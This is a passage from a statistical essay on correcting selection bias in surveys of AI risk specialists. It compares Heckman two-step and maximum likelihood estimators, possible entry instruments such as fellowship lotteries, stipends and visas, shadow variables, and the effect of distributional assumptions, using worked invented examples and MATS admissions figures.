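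| An instrument recorded for both groups | Separating *ρσλ* from *xβ* | No |

For non-entrants, the probit uses only their characteristics and the fact that they did not enter, so they do not have to give an opinion about AI risk. A researcher might collect these characteristics from publication records or CVs without contacting anyone.

The correction needs specialists who faced different chances of entering the field. A single entry rate borrowed from another source is not enough, because it gives every specialist the same λ. If 2% of some pool enters the field, for example, every Summit attendee has a λ of 2.42. The Summit's median of 25% can stand in for the attendees' average, which is then −1.10 in log-odds. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *ρσ* and the pool's average. The pool's average is 25% if *ρσ* is 0, 9% if it is 0.5, and 3% if it is 1, and the Summit's data fit all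 three equally well.

An extension called a *switching regression* also uses outsiders' opinions. It has one outcome equation for Y(1), which surveyors observe for specialists, and another for Y(0), which they observe for everyone else. Each outcome has its own correlation with entry. Toomet and Henningsen note that the correlation between the two outcomes plays no role in the estimation, because surveyors never observe both for the same person. The two-step version estimates the two outcome equations separately, so outsiders' answers help to measure learning but don't make the estimate of Y(1) more precise.

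### Estimating everything at once

*Maximum likelihood* is the main alternative to the two-step procedure. It searches for the values of β, γ, σ and ρ that together make the observed data most probable. A person who stayed out contributes the probability of staying out, 1 − Φ(*zγ*). A specialist contributes the product of two terms:

(1/σ) φ(*r*) × Φ( (*zγ* + *ρr*) / √(1 − ρ²) ), where *r* = (*y* − *xβ*)/σ

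The first term is the likelihood of that answer in the whole pool. The second is the probability that a person who would give that answer enters the field. If ρ is positive, this probability rises with *y*, so under the model high estimates are overrepresented among specialists.

The two-step procedure became popular partly because computing was expensive. Toomet and Henningsen report that in 1976 a two-step estimate cost $15 and a maximum likelihood estimate $700. Heckman recommended the two-step method for exploration and for finding good starting values. Both methods now run almost instantly. Maximum likelihood keeps ρ between −1 and 1, and it makes better use of the data if the errors are normal. For the latter point, Bushway and colleagues cite several simulation studies, including Leung and Yu's *On the Choice Between Sample Selection and Two-Part Models* (1996).

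Its weaknesses are that it relies more heavily on normality and that its search for the best-fitting estimates can fail. Toomet and Henningsen fitted the model to a textbook dataset on married women's wages. From one set of starting values, the search stopped at a ρ of almost exactly 1. When they used a more robust search to choose the starting values, the program found a solution that fitted the data better than the published textbook estimate. An analyst should therefore try several sets of starting values.

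The two-step procedure almost always produces an estimate. Bushway and colleagues call this a mixed blessing, since it can give researchers false confidence in a model that the data hardly support. Running both methods takes little effort, and a large difference between their estimates is a warning that the model is wrong or that the data contain too little information about ρ.

### What happens without an instrument

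The example worked because the lottery was unrelated to beliefs. Suppose instead that the group with 2% entry were engineers and the group with 8% entry were philosophers, and that the two groups might differ in their beliefs even after equal study. The outcome equation would then need a term for that difference. There would be three unknowns but only two averages, so no estimate would be possible.

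With a continuous characteristic such as age, software will produce an estimate even without an instrument, because λ is a curved function of the entry index while *xβ* is a straight-line function of age. Any curve in the specialists' answers that matches the curve of λ then counts as selection.

λ is almost a straight-line function of the entry index where entry is rare. As the entry rate rises from 0.6% to 16%, λ falls from 2.82 to 1.53 and stays within about 0.02 of a straight line joining those two points. If specialists' entry indices are spread evenly over that range, a straight line accounts for 99.97% of the variation in λ. The regression can then barely separate the effect of λ from that of age, a problem called *collinearity*. The standard error of the coefficient on λ is about sixty times what it would be if λ varied independently of age.

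Toomet and Henningsen simulated the effect in a milder case, where about two thirds of people pass the filter. The true level was 0 and the true ρ was −0.7 in every run. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Simulation (500 people) | Estimated level | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|
| With an instrument | 0.00 (0.13) | −0.54 (0.15) |
| Without one | −0.55 (0.56) | −0.13 (0.73) |
| Without one, but with a covariate that varies ten times as widely | 0.19 (0.14) | −0.77 (0.09) |

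Without the instrument, the standard error of the level was more than four times as large. A test for selection bias in that run would also have detected none, since an estimate of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.73 is compatible with zero. Researchers sometimes take such a result as evidence that selection is unimportant, which is a mistake when the test had so little chance of detecting it. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* found in simulations that the usual test of the coefficient on λ can be unreliable when collinearity is severe, while the likelihood ratio test, which is based on maximum likelihood, kept its power.

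The result in the bottom row of the table probably can't be reproduced for AI risk. The covariate there varied so widely that some people were almost certain to pass the filter, so selection hardly affected their average, which was close to the true level. To reproduce this, an analyst would need measured characteristics that made a career in AI risk nearly inevitable, and it is hard to think of any that aren't also related to beliefs about the risk.

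Toomet and Henningsen also drew the simulated errors from a normal distribution, which helped the estimates because the model assumes that distribution. Lee and Liu (2025) point out in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* that without such an assumption, a selection model generally has no single solution unless there is an instrument. Even unlimited data would leave a range of possible answers.

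Published studies have run into collinearity too. Bushway and colleagues describe two studies of criminal sentencing in which the correction term had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the severity of the crime. The researchers could estimate their models only by leaving severity out of the equation for sentence length, although severity is an obvious cause of long sentences. Only four of the 25 articles that Bushway and colleagues reviewed used a potentially valid instrument.

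Before looking at any corrected result, an analyst can check for collinearity by regressing the estimated λ on the other covariates. If the covariates explain nearly all of the variation in λ, the correction will be unstable. Leung and Yu proposed a more formal check of how much trouble the collinearity is likely to cause, and Bushway and colleagues applied it to sentencing data from Pennsylvania.

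Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviews the simulation studies and recommends checking for collinearity before choosing an estimator. If collinearity is not a problem, he prefers maximum likelihood, though the two-step procedure also gives reasonable results. If collinearity is a problem, the most robust of the simple methods is an ordinary regression on the selected sample, without λ. That regression is biased, but its estimates vary much less from sample to sample, so any one of them may be closer to the truth than a corrected estimate.

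This advice is more useful for estimating the effect of schooling on wages than for correcting a survey of AI risk specialists, because leaving λ out may do little harm to a slope but leaves the full selection bias in an average. An ordinary regression on the selected sample gives the specialists' average, adjusted at most for measured characteristics such as age. An analyst who has no instrument and finds severe collinearity should report that average as uncorrected.

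## Finding a variable that affects entry into the field but not beliefs about risk

In the worked example, an invented lottery made entry easier for half of the potential entrants, and the correction relied entirely on comparing specialists from the two halves. Nobody appears to have run such a lottery. An analyst with real data has to find something that happened to have the same effect, or persuade a funder to create it. Lee and Liu note that credible instruments are hard to find in economics too.

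### What an entry instrument has to do

If the target is the average Y(1), the belief that potential entrants would hold as specialists, an instrument has to meet four conditions:

1. It changes people's chances of becoming specialists by enough to measure.
2. It is unrelated to what people believed beforehand, and to anything else unmeasured that shapes their Y(1).
3. It has no effect of its own on Y(1). Two people who differ only in the instrument would hold the same belief if both became specialists.
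4. The analyst knows its value for people who stayed out as well as for those who entered.

The second and third conditions need to hold only among people with the same measured characteristics, so an instrument may be related to age if the model includes age. Researchers can use data to check whether the first and fourth hold. They can partly check the second if somebody recorded beliefs before entry. They cannot check the third, because nobody can observe the same specialist both with and without the instrument.

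Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, state similar requirements formally and add that the instrument must not affect different people's decisions in opposite directions. A larger grant may leave many decisions unchanged, but it must not keep out anyone whom a smaller grant would have brought in. Heckman's selection equation already assumes this, since each variable in *z* has the same weight for everyone.

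### Belief as a reason to enter

The method can still be used even though belief about the risk is one of the main reasons people enter this field. In an extreme invented case, belief is the only reason to enter, and study changes nobody's mind. Beliefs in the pool of potential entrants follow a normal curve in log-odds, with an average of −2.5 (7.6%) and a standard deviation of 1.5. In one half of the pool, the cost of changing careers keeps out everyone who puts the risk below 64%, so 2% enter. In the other half, a randomly assigned grant lowers that threshold to 40%, and 8% enter.

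The specialists average 1.13 in log-odds (76%) in the first half and 0.29 (57%) in the second. The values of λ are 2.42 and 1.86, as in the earlier example. Dividing the difference in averages by the difference in λ gives *ρσ* = 0.84 / 0.56 = 1.5. The estimate of the pool's average is 1.13 − 2.42 × 1.5 = −2.5, which matches the true value. The method works even though ρ is 1, the highest value it can take, because the grant changed how worried a person had to be to enter the field without changing how worried anyone was.

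Unlike that grant, most things that draw people into AI risk, such as a book, a course or a worried friend, do so by raising their estimate of the risk. Part of that increase probably remains after they become specialists. People who read the book and people who didn't would then have different average estimates even if all of them entered the field.

Even a small effect on beliefs can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. In the earlier example, specialists averaged −0.9 where entry was harder and −1.3 where it was easier, and the corrected figure was 6.8%. Suppose that whatever made entry easier also raised people's Y(1) by 0.4 log-odds units, enough to move 6.8% to 9.8%. Specialists would then average −0.9 where entry was easier too, so the analyst would conclude that there was no selection and report 29%.

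The error in the corrected average is about 4.3 times the persuasive effect, because the correction gives the group with easier entry a weight of 4.30. This weight grows as the two entry rates get closer, so an instrument with a weak effect on entry needs to have almost no persuasive effect.

A persuasive instrument could still be valid if years in the field bring everybody to the same view, however they first heard about it. Early persuasion would then affect who enters but have no lasting effect on Y(1). An analyst relying on this would need evidence that the effect fades, such as similar answers from specialists who entered by very different routes but have done the same amount of study.

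### Student groups, hubs and colleagues

A **student AI safety group** at someone's university probably raises their chance of entering the field, and an analyst could find out which universities had one and when. It fails the third condition, because these groups spend much of their time persuading students that the risk matters. The second condition is doubtful too, since groups start where students are already worried. Comparing students who enrolled at the same university shortly before and after a group opened would help with the second condition but not the third.

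**Living near a hub** makes it easier to enter the field without moving. The winter 2027 round of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, takes place mainly in Berkeley and London. But worried people move to such places because the field is there, so current address is related to beliefs about risk. An analyst could instead use the place where someone grew up. But a person from Berkeley has probably heard more about AI than a person from Nebraska, from both worried researchers and enthusiastic engineers, so the direction of any remaining bias is hard to predict. The effect on entry may also be small, because MATS pays for fellows' housing, meals and travel.

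**A colleague's move into the field** fails the third condition because colleagues explain why they are leaving. They may also pass on news of vacancies, which makes entry easier without changing beliefs, but researchers could not separate the two effects in the data. People also tend to work with others who share their interests, so a researcher whose colleague leaves for AI safety was probably already more interested in the subject.

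### Pay, grants and visas

**Changes in pay** come much closer to the ideal, because they can make a career affordable without exposing people to any argument about AI. MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month for autumn 2026 and $6,400 a month for the following winter, a rise of 28%. A correction needs to compare the people whom the higher stipend attracted with those who would have come for less, and the first group should be, on average, a little less worried.

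Everyone who applied for the same round faced the same stipend, so an analyst could only compare people who applied by the June deadline with people who applied by the September one. Any news about AI in between would affect the second group's beliefs. MATS also raised the computing budget for technical projects between the two rounds, which may have attracted a different kind of applicant. The extra stipend is less than $4,000 over a twelve-week programme, which is unlikely to decide many careers.

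**Grants** have the same timing problem on a larger scale. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a fund that had been supporting AI safety projects collapsed with it. The loss of funding had nothing to do with evidence about AI risk, but it isn't a clean natural experiment because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and beliefs about AI changed along with the funding. Comparing people who lost a grant with people who never had one would avoid the timing problem, but the fund had chosen its grantees, presumably in part for their views. In ordinary times, donors tend to give more when they become more worried, and the news that worries them also reaches potential entrants.

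Visa rules can make it easier or harder to enter the field without changing anyone's beliefs about risk. Nationality alone is a poor instrument because beliefs about AI may differ between countries. A rule change that affects only some nationalities is better, since the analyst can compare how the groups' answers changed. The United States has also long allocated many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery, so by design the outcome would not depend on applicants' beliefs about risk.

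The requirement that visas are most likely to fail is that the instrument push everyone in the same direction. A work visa lets one engineer take a job at an AI safety organisation in California, but lets another take a better-paid job building AI products instead of joining a safety group in London. If the two effects are of similar size, the visa hardly changes the overall rate of entry, which leaves too little variation in entry for the correction to use. If one is larger, the comparison between visa winners and losers mixes people who entered because of the visa with people who stayed out because of it.

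### Fellowship admissions

Fellowships are the most promising place to look for such a variable, because they control entry directly and keep records of the people they reject. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 round, 804 of which reached the final stage. Mentors ranked 189 people, and 126 applicants (5.7%) received offers.

Simply comparing accepted with rejected applicants would fail the second condition. MATS asked applicants to rank several AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 for agreement with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score:

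| Fifth of applicants, by agreement score | Average score | Share ranked by at least one mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants who already saw the risks the way the programme did were thus about four times as likely to make a mentor's list. The score measures which risks people put first, not how probable they think a catastrophe is, and a high score may partly reflect knowledge of the subject. The correlation is also only 0.14. Still, admission depends on something close to prior belief.

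An *admission cut-off* could avoid this problem. If a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 are nearly alike, and luck largely decides which of them gets in. Economists call a comparison of people just above and just below a cut-off a *regression discontinuity*. In 2026, MATS used a score of this kind, combining research skills, technical ability and softer skills, to choose who reached the final stage.

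That cut-off would not work as an instrument. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways to advance without meeting it, including a top result in a coding test and recommendations matching applicants to particular mentors. The published scores also don't show a clear cut-off. The 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced by the regular route averaged 0.06, while the rejected applicants in one comparison averaged 1.78, so some scores are probably missing or recorded on different scales.

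The other reason is that applicants who narrowly passed the cut-off were about as unlikely to become fellows as those who narrowly missed it. According to the overview of the analysis by MATS (2026), mentors almost never ranked finalists whose scores were in the lowest tenths. The decisive selection came later, when each mentor ranked only a few people, using their own judgement.

Comparing the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list is more useful, because both groups had impressed at least one mentor. But with so few people, an analyst would need to combine several rounds or fellowships.

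### What rejected applicants do next

Any version of this comparison requires rejection to keep at least some people out of the field, but many rejected applicants try again. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 15.2% of these returning applicants made a mentor's list, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. As a result, nearly half of the ranked applicants whose history is known (86 of 188) had applied in an earlier round.

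Other rejected applicants enter the field by a different route. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who was rejected by two other fellowships and by eight of nine MATS mentor groups, but still got into MATS. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges programmes to use rejection letters that direct people towards other opportunities. If programmes follow this advice, rejection will have even less effect on who ends up in the field.

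*Where do AI safety fellows go?* collected the careers of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships. Preliminary results suggest that about 80% still work in AI safety and that 21.5% did more than one fellowship. The data cover only people who got in, so they can't show how many would have entered the field anyway. An analyst would also need career data on rejected applicants, much of which is probably available from public profiles.

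Rejection itself may also affect applicants. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that the organisers of a student fellowship suspected rejection made people less interested in getting involved. If disappointment only keeps people out of the field, it strengthens the instrument, but if it also makes them more dismissive of the risk, and they keep some of that attitude after entering by another route, it violates the third condition.

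### What an admissions lottery could recover

A lottery among qualified applicants would meet the second condition by design, and it might harm programmes less than they fear. In three earlier MATS rounds, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, so MATS calls selection from applications fundamentally noisy. Choosing at random among applicants near the cutoff may work about as well as choosing carefully.

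It would also give quite precise results. Suppose a programme with 126 places draws names at random from 378 finalists. Five years later, 80% of the winners are specialists, and so are 40% of the losers, who found other ways in. These rates are invented. λ is 0.35 for the winners and 0.97 for the losers, and the formula becomes:

corrected average = 1.57 × (winners' average) − 0.57 × (losers' average)

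The two weights are smaller here than in the earlier example, where they were 4.30 and −3.30, because most winners enter the field and the correction extrapolates less. With the same spread of answers as in that example, a corrected estimate of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 28%, from only about 200 specialists. A persuasive effect of the fellowship would also bias the estimate less, because the formula would multiply it by 1.57 instead of 4.30.

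Whether the lottery is valid depends on what is being estimated. The fellowship changes fellows' beliefs, because they spend months studying the subject with specialists. The lottery is still valid for estimating the average Y(1) if the fellowship changes beliefs only in the way that becoming a specialist by any other route would. Applicants who lose the lottery but enter the field through a PhD programme must end up with the beliefs they would have held as former fellows. This condition could fail if, say, fellows absorb the views of unusually worried mentors.

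The same calculation can't recover the average Y(0), the belief people would hold without specialising, because specialists' answers include what they learned and adjusting for who entered doesn't remove it. The lottery would be valid for estimating Y(0) from non-specialists' answers only if it had no effect on their views. But some winners attend the fellowship, spend months on the subject and then leave the field. Winning changed their Y(0) directly, so the third condition fails.

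The more serious limit is that a lottery among applicants recovers the average Y(1) only for applicants, and most of the selection happens before people apply. The model can't extrapolate to the thousands of conference authors who never considered applying, because the lottery didn't change their chance of entry, which was close to zero.

To reach people who would never apply, a funder would have to randomise before the application stage. It could randomly select half of the people presenting papers at large machine learning conferences and offer each a salary to move into AI risk research. The offer itself might persuade people that the risk is serious, since it shows that somebody is willing to pay for research on it. The funder could reduce this problem by sending everyone the same description of the field and varying only the amount of money.

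Reproducing the invented example, in which 800 of 10,000 people enter with help, would cost $48 million for a single year at the $5,000 a month that MATS paid in autumn 2026. The researchers would then have to wait several years for the entrants to become specialists. Randomised payments and reminders can correct for who answers a survey far more cheaply, but they don't affect who joined the field.

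### Turning the instrument round

Variables that affect entry without affecting belief are rare, but the opposite kind can also be used. In *A new instrumental method for dealing with endogenous selection*, D'Haultfoeuille (2010) argues that ordinary instruments are hard to find when the outcome itself drives selection. He shows that an analyst can then use what statisticians now call a *shadow variable*, which is related to the outcome but has no link with selection once the outcome is fixed.

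One of his examples is a survey that asks whether people took drugs in the past month. People who did may refuse to answer for that reason. The local price of drugs affects how many people use them but probably doesn't affect willingness to answer in any other way. If fewer people respond where drugs are cheap, the analyst can infer how strongly drug use discourages people from responding.

For AI risk, the obvious candidate is general pessimism, measured before people chose their careers. Pessimists presumably give higher estimates of many risks, including this one. Suppose that a person's chance of entering the field depends only on their Y(1), and that pessimism makes no further difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, count a Y(1) of 10% or more as high and anything less as low. The numbers are invented:

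| | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Specialists with a high estimate | 400 | 100 |
| Specialists with a low estimate | 60 | 90 |

Among the 650 specialists, 77% have a high estimate. Let *a* be the number of people in the pool whom each specialist with a high estimate represents, and *b* the same number for each specialist with a low estimate. Because entry depends on belief alone, *a* and *b* are the same for pessimists and optimists, which gives two equations:

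400*a* + 60*b* = 10,000
100*a* + 90*b* = 10,000

The solution is *a* = 10 and *b* = 100, so one in ten people with a high estimate enters the field, compared with one in a hundred people with a low estimate. The 500 specialists with high estimates therefore represent 5,000 of the 20,000 people in the pool, which makes the corrected share with a high estimate 25%.

This calculation uses no normal curve. In general notation, *D* is 1 for people who enter and 0 for everyone else, *Z* is the shadow variable, and *Q*(*Y*) is the probability of entry for someone with belief *Y*. The analyst looks for the function *Q* that satisfies

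E[ *D* / *Q*(*Y*) | *Z* ] = 1

for every value of *Z*. An ordinary instrument used without a distributional assumption generally leaves a range of possible answers unless some people are almost certain to enter. D'Haultfoeuille proves that a shadow variable gives a single answer, if two further conditions hold.

One of them, *completeness*, requires the shadow variable to carry enough information about the outcome. If belief has two levels, any correlation between pessimism and belief satisfies it. If belief has ten levels, the analyst needs at least ten levels of pessimism, each with a distinct pattern of beliefs.

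The other condition is that some people at every level of belief enter the field. This is a problem for AI risk, where the lowest answer at the Summit was 5%. If nobody who would put the risk at 0.1% ever becomes a specialist, no weighting can correct for their absence, because the data include none of them.

An advantage of the method is that the analyst needs to know each person's earlier pessimism only for the specialists. For the rest of the pool, its distribution is enough, and that could come from another source such as a census or a large survey. Asking specialists today how pessimistic they used to be would not be good enough, because years of thinking about catastrophe may have changed both their outlook and their memory of what it used to be.

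### Why pessimism probably fails

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) acknowledges that a convincing shadow variable is hard to find in any field. It gives the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers' assessments were missing. Parents had also assessed their children, and their reports were related to what a teacher would have said but probably did not affect whether the teacher filled in the form. *Efficient Nonparametric Inference for Mediation Analysis with Nonignorable Missing Confounders* (2024) suggests more generally that an imperfect measurement of the missing variable may work as a shadow variable.

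A person's opinion about AI risk before entry has a flaw here, even though by that reasoning it looks even better than general pessimism, as an early and imperfect measurement of their later opinion. People choose careers using the opinion they have at the time, so the earlier opinion affects entry even when Y(1) is the same. If two people would both say 20% as specialists, but one starts at 15% and the other at 1%, the first is much more likely to enter. Pessimism has a weaker version of the same flaw, because it also acts through the earlier opinion. The problem would disappear if study changed everyone's log-odds by the same amount, but the correction is supposed to detect, among other things, selection on how people respond to evidence.

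**Taste** breaks the condition too. Some pessimists may be drawn to work on disasters, while others may think nothing can be done and choose a more cheerful career. Suppose pessimists in the invented example are 20% more likely to enter than optimists with the same belief. There would then be 480 pessimistic specialists with high estimates and 72 with low ones. The method would put the share of the pool with a high estimate at 14.5%, although the true share is still 25%. If pessimists were 20% less likely to enter, the method would give 37%.

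**Talent** and **social ties** can break the condition even if they are unrelated to pessimism. Programmes select for technical ability. Suppose that people with more of it also find the abstract arguments for AI risk more convincing. An optimist with a high estimate must have some reason for it other than pessimism, and technical ability is a likely one. Among people with the same high estimate, optimists will therefore tend to be more able than pessimists and more likely to get in, so entry depends on pessimism even at a fixed level of belief.

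Friends in the field have the same effect, since they persuade people and help them find positions. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other kind. A Heckman model allows for unmeasured causes shared by entry and belief, which ρ represents. The shadow-variable method assumes there are none apart from belief itself, so it replaces one demanding assumption with another.

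The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If pessimists were 50% more likely to enter than optimists with the same belief, solving the two equations would give *a* = 0, meaning that each specialist with a high estimate represented nobody. That is impossible, because every specialist represents at least themselves. D'Haultfoeuille shows that the data can reject the assumption only when no valid set of probabilities solves the equations. The 20% violations above pass this test, although they produce answers that are wrong by ten percentage points or more.

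He also offers a fallback for analysts who will assume only the direction of the effects. The assumptions are that pessimism never lowers the chance of entry among people with the same risk estimate, and that a higher risk estimate never lowers it among equally pessimistic people. The shadow-variable estimate is then a lower limit for the share of the pool with a high risk estimate. The upper limit comes from reweighting the specialists' answers so that the shares of pessimists and optimists match those in the pool. When pessimists are 20% more likely to enter, the limits are 14.5% and 70%. This range contains the true 25% but is very wide, and the lower limit is valid only if fatalism doesn't keep pessimists out of the field.

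Even a valid shadow variable may be too weak to be useful. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, simulated data in which ignoring the missing answers gave a typical error of 0.50. With 500 people and a shadow variable whose correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome was 0.05, one standard version of the correction did worse, with a typical error of 0.73. At a correlation of 0.5, the error fell to 0.10. With 2,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, a reliable method of calculating 95% confidence intervals for the effect of the outcome on selection gave an interval bounded at both ends in only about a third of the simulations. Nobody seems to have measured how closely early pessimism predicts specialists' estimates of AI risk, but a correlation of 0.2 would not be surprising.

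Bücker also re-examined a German bank's data on 9,780 loan applications, where repayment was known only for the 4,000 that the bank accepted. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote had used months at the current address as its shadow variable, because they had almost no effect on acceptance. But they also had almost no relation to repayment. The data were compatible with a good borrower's odds of acceptance being anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of a bad one.

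None of the 13 characteristics in the bank's records would have done better, and Bücker proves that this was not due to chance. When a selector scores people to predict the outcome, any characteristic that improves the prediction affects the score and therefore selection. The only possible shadow variables left are characteristics that predict the outcome in a form the score can't use.

People who decide for themselves whether to enter a field know their own beliefs, so unlike the bank, they don't need to predict them. Admissions committees are more like the bank. A committee that wants applicants who will stay committed to reducing AI risk will use whatever it can see that predicts their later beliefs, such as the courses they have taken or the risks they rank first, so none of these can then serve as a shadow variable. Pessimism has a modest advantage because application forms don't usually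 ask about it, although an interviewer may still notice it.

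## What the correction assumes about the distribution of beliefs

Even with a perfect instrument, a survey measures only the beliefs of people who enter the field. In the lottery example, 92 of every 100 potential entrants would have stayed out with or without help, and the correction estimated their average belief by extending a normal curve. Other curves fit the specialists' beliefs equally well but give very different averages for all potential entrants.

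### What joint normality requires

Heckman's model assumes that the unobserved push towards the field, *u*, and the unobserved part of the belief, *e*, are *jointly normal*. This combines several assumptions:

1. The push follows a bell curve across the pool.
2. The average belief rises in a straight line with the push, by *ρσ* log-odds units for each standard deviation.
3. Individual beliefs scatter around that line in a bell curve, which is equally wide at every level of push.

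The two-step procedure relies on the first two assumptions, while maximum likelihood relies on all of them. Nothing known about AI risk implies any of them. French and Taber (2010), in *Identification of Models of the Labor Market*, remark that the distributional assumptions in applied work rarely come from theory. Researchers mostly adopt these assumptions for convenience, and the assumptions often affect the results.

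### One group of specialists, three corrected averages

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of a pool enters the field, that these specialists' average belief is 25% (−1.10 in log-odds), and that *ρσ* is 0.75. Suppose also that belief rises linearly with the push. The specialists' average then exceeds the pool's by 0.75 times the average push among the top 1%, which depends on the shape of the push's distribution. Each distribution below has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

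- **Normal.** The top 1% starts at 2.33, where the height of the curve is 0.0267. Dividing by 0.01 gives an average push of 2.67.
- **t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.** This is a bell curve with thicker tails, so extreme values are more common. Before rescaling, the top 1% starts at 3.36, where the height is 0.01091. The average above that point is 0.01091 × (5 + 3.36²) / (4 × 0.01) = 4.45. Dividing by the standard deviation, 1.29, gives 3.45.
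- **Uniform.** Every value between −1.73 and 1.73 is equally likely. The top 1% lies between 1.70 and 1.73 and averages 1.71.

| Distribution of the push | Average push of specialists | Correction (× 0.75) | Pool's average log-odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.71 | 1.29 | −2.38 | 8.4% |
| Normal | 2.67 | 2.00 | −3.10 | 4.3% |
| t, five degrees of freedom | 3.45 | 2.59 | −3.69 | 2.4% |

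In practice the analyst also has to estimate *ρσ*, and the assumed shape affects that estimate too. In the lottery example, specialists averaged −0.9 where 2% entered and −1.3 where 8% entered. The normal curve gave a *ρσ* of 0.71 and a pool average of 6.8%. The t-distribution gives 0.41 and 10.9%, and the uniform distribution gives 3.85 and 0.06%. The order has reversed because, with thick tails, the average push differs a lot between the top 2% and the top 8%, so a small *ρσ* is enough to explain the gap between the two groups of specialists. The average push hardly differs under a uniform distribution, so *ρσ* has to be much larger.

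An analyst could reasonably dismiss the uniform result, because it assumes that beliefs in the pool are spread evenly from below one in a million to about 32%. Choosing between 6.8% and 10.9% is much harder, because the normal curve and the t-distribution look alike except in the tails.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that belief rises with the push in a straight line. Suppose the specialists still average 25% and the push is still normal, but belief rises with the push only among people more than one standard deviation above average. Everyone below that point has the same average belief. The specialists' answers would look exactly the same, because they are all more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, but the pool's average would be 9.2% instead of 4.3%.

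### Why most applied work can avoid the problem

Economists who use selection models usually want a slope, such as the effect of another year of schooling on wages, and they can estimate one without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose engineers are less inclined than philosophers to enter the field, but a lottery gives engineers enough help that 5% of each group enters. If the unobserved causes of entry and belief work the same way in both groups, both groups of specialists have the same selection bias. Subtracting one group's average belief from the other's removes that bias, whatever its size, and leaves the average difference in belief between all engineers and all philosophers. French and Taber set out this argument in general form.

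The subtraction also removes the level, which a correction of a risk survey is meant to estimate. In the outcome equation, the level comes from the *intercept*, the constant term in *xβ*. If an analyst raises the intercept by one unit and lowers the selection bias by one unit, the model predicts the same answers from specialists. For this reason, *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025), which shows how to estimate slopes without an instrument, sets the intercept to zero.

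Heckman pointed out in the 1970s that when everybody has the same chance of being observed, selection biases only the intercept. But some economic questions need the intercept. Andrews and Schafgans (1998), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Intercept of a Sample Selection Model*, give the examples of the wage gap between unionised and other workers and the net benefit of a social programme. Their estimator avoids distributional assumptions but places heavy requirements on the data.

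### Learning the level from people almost certain to enter

If nearly everyone in some group enters the field, the group's average has hardly any selection bias, whatever the distribution of the push, so the analyst can use it without a correction. Economists call this *identification at infinity*, because in Heckman's model the entry index would have to be infinite for the chance of entry to reach 100%.

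French and Taber explain the idea with workers who choose between fishing and hunting. To learn what the whole population could earn by fishing, an economist looks at times when rabbits are nearly worthless and almost everyone fishes. They show that the economist needs such times unless she assumes a functional form, though they concede that looking for people without a selection problem may seem like cheating. If the chance of fishing never rises above some limit below one, some people always hunt, and the data contain no information about what they would earn by fishing.

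Pan (2023), in *On semiparametric estimation of the intercept of the sample selection model*, gives the formula that Heckman proposed in 1990. In the notation used here, it is:

estimated intercept = average of (*y* − effects of measured characteristics), over specialists whose entry index is above a threshold

Andrews and Schafgans replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that people just above it count for less. This made it possible to calculate the estimator's margin of error.

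A higher threshold reduces the bias but leaves fewer people to average. Pan reports that researchers usually try several thresholds chosen by simple rules, and that the results can contradict each other. His method ranks people by entry index and uses the data to decide how far down the ranking to go. It still requires that the people at the top of the ranking are almost certain to enter. If their chance of entry were only 8%, the formula would still produce an estimate, but it would contain most of the selection bias.

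The next table shows how much a high entry rate helps, again with a *ρσ* of 0.75 and specialists who average 25%. The last column assumes only that the push has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a share *s* of the pool enters, the average push among entrants can then be anything from just above 0 to √((1 − *s*)/*s*).

| Share of the pool that enters | Corrected average with a normal push | Possible range with any distribution |
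|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.02% to 25% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 13.6% to 25% |
| 80% | 20.4% | 18.6% to 25% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 23.6% to 25% |

With 1% entry, the assumed curve determines almost everything about the corrected average. With 99% entry it hardly matters.

Few identifiable groups are almost certain to enter AI risk work. Alumni of AI safety fellowships come closest, since about 80% of those in one dataset still work in the field. But most of them applied, and mentors chose them, partly because of what they already believed. A high entry rate helps only if its cause is unrelated to belief. The hypothetical fellowship lottery, in which 80% of winners became specialists, would meet that condition for applicants, but nothing comparable exists for machine learning researchers in general.

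Even where suitable groups exist, averaging their answers is not always better than assuming normality. *Semiparametric Estimation of a Sample Selection Model* (Schafgans, 1997) compared Andrews and Schafgans's estimator with Heckman's two-step intercept on simulated data. Andrews and Schafgans's was more accurate for a variety of distributions and thresholds, but Heckman's was more accurate when the errors were close to normal. Discarding most of the sample reduces precision, and the bias it avoids may be small.

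### How risk estimates strain the model

Log-odds keep every prediction between 0% and 100%, but they don't make beliefs normal, and they make answers of 0% harder to handle.

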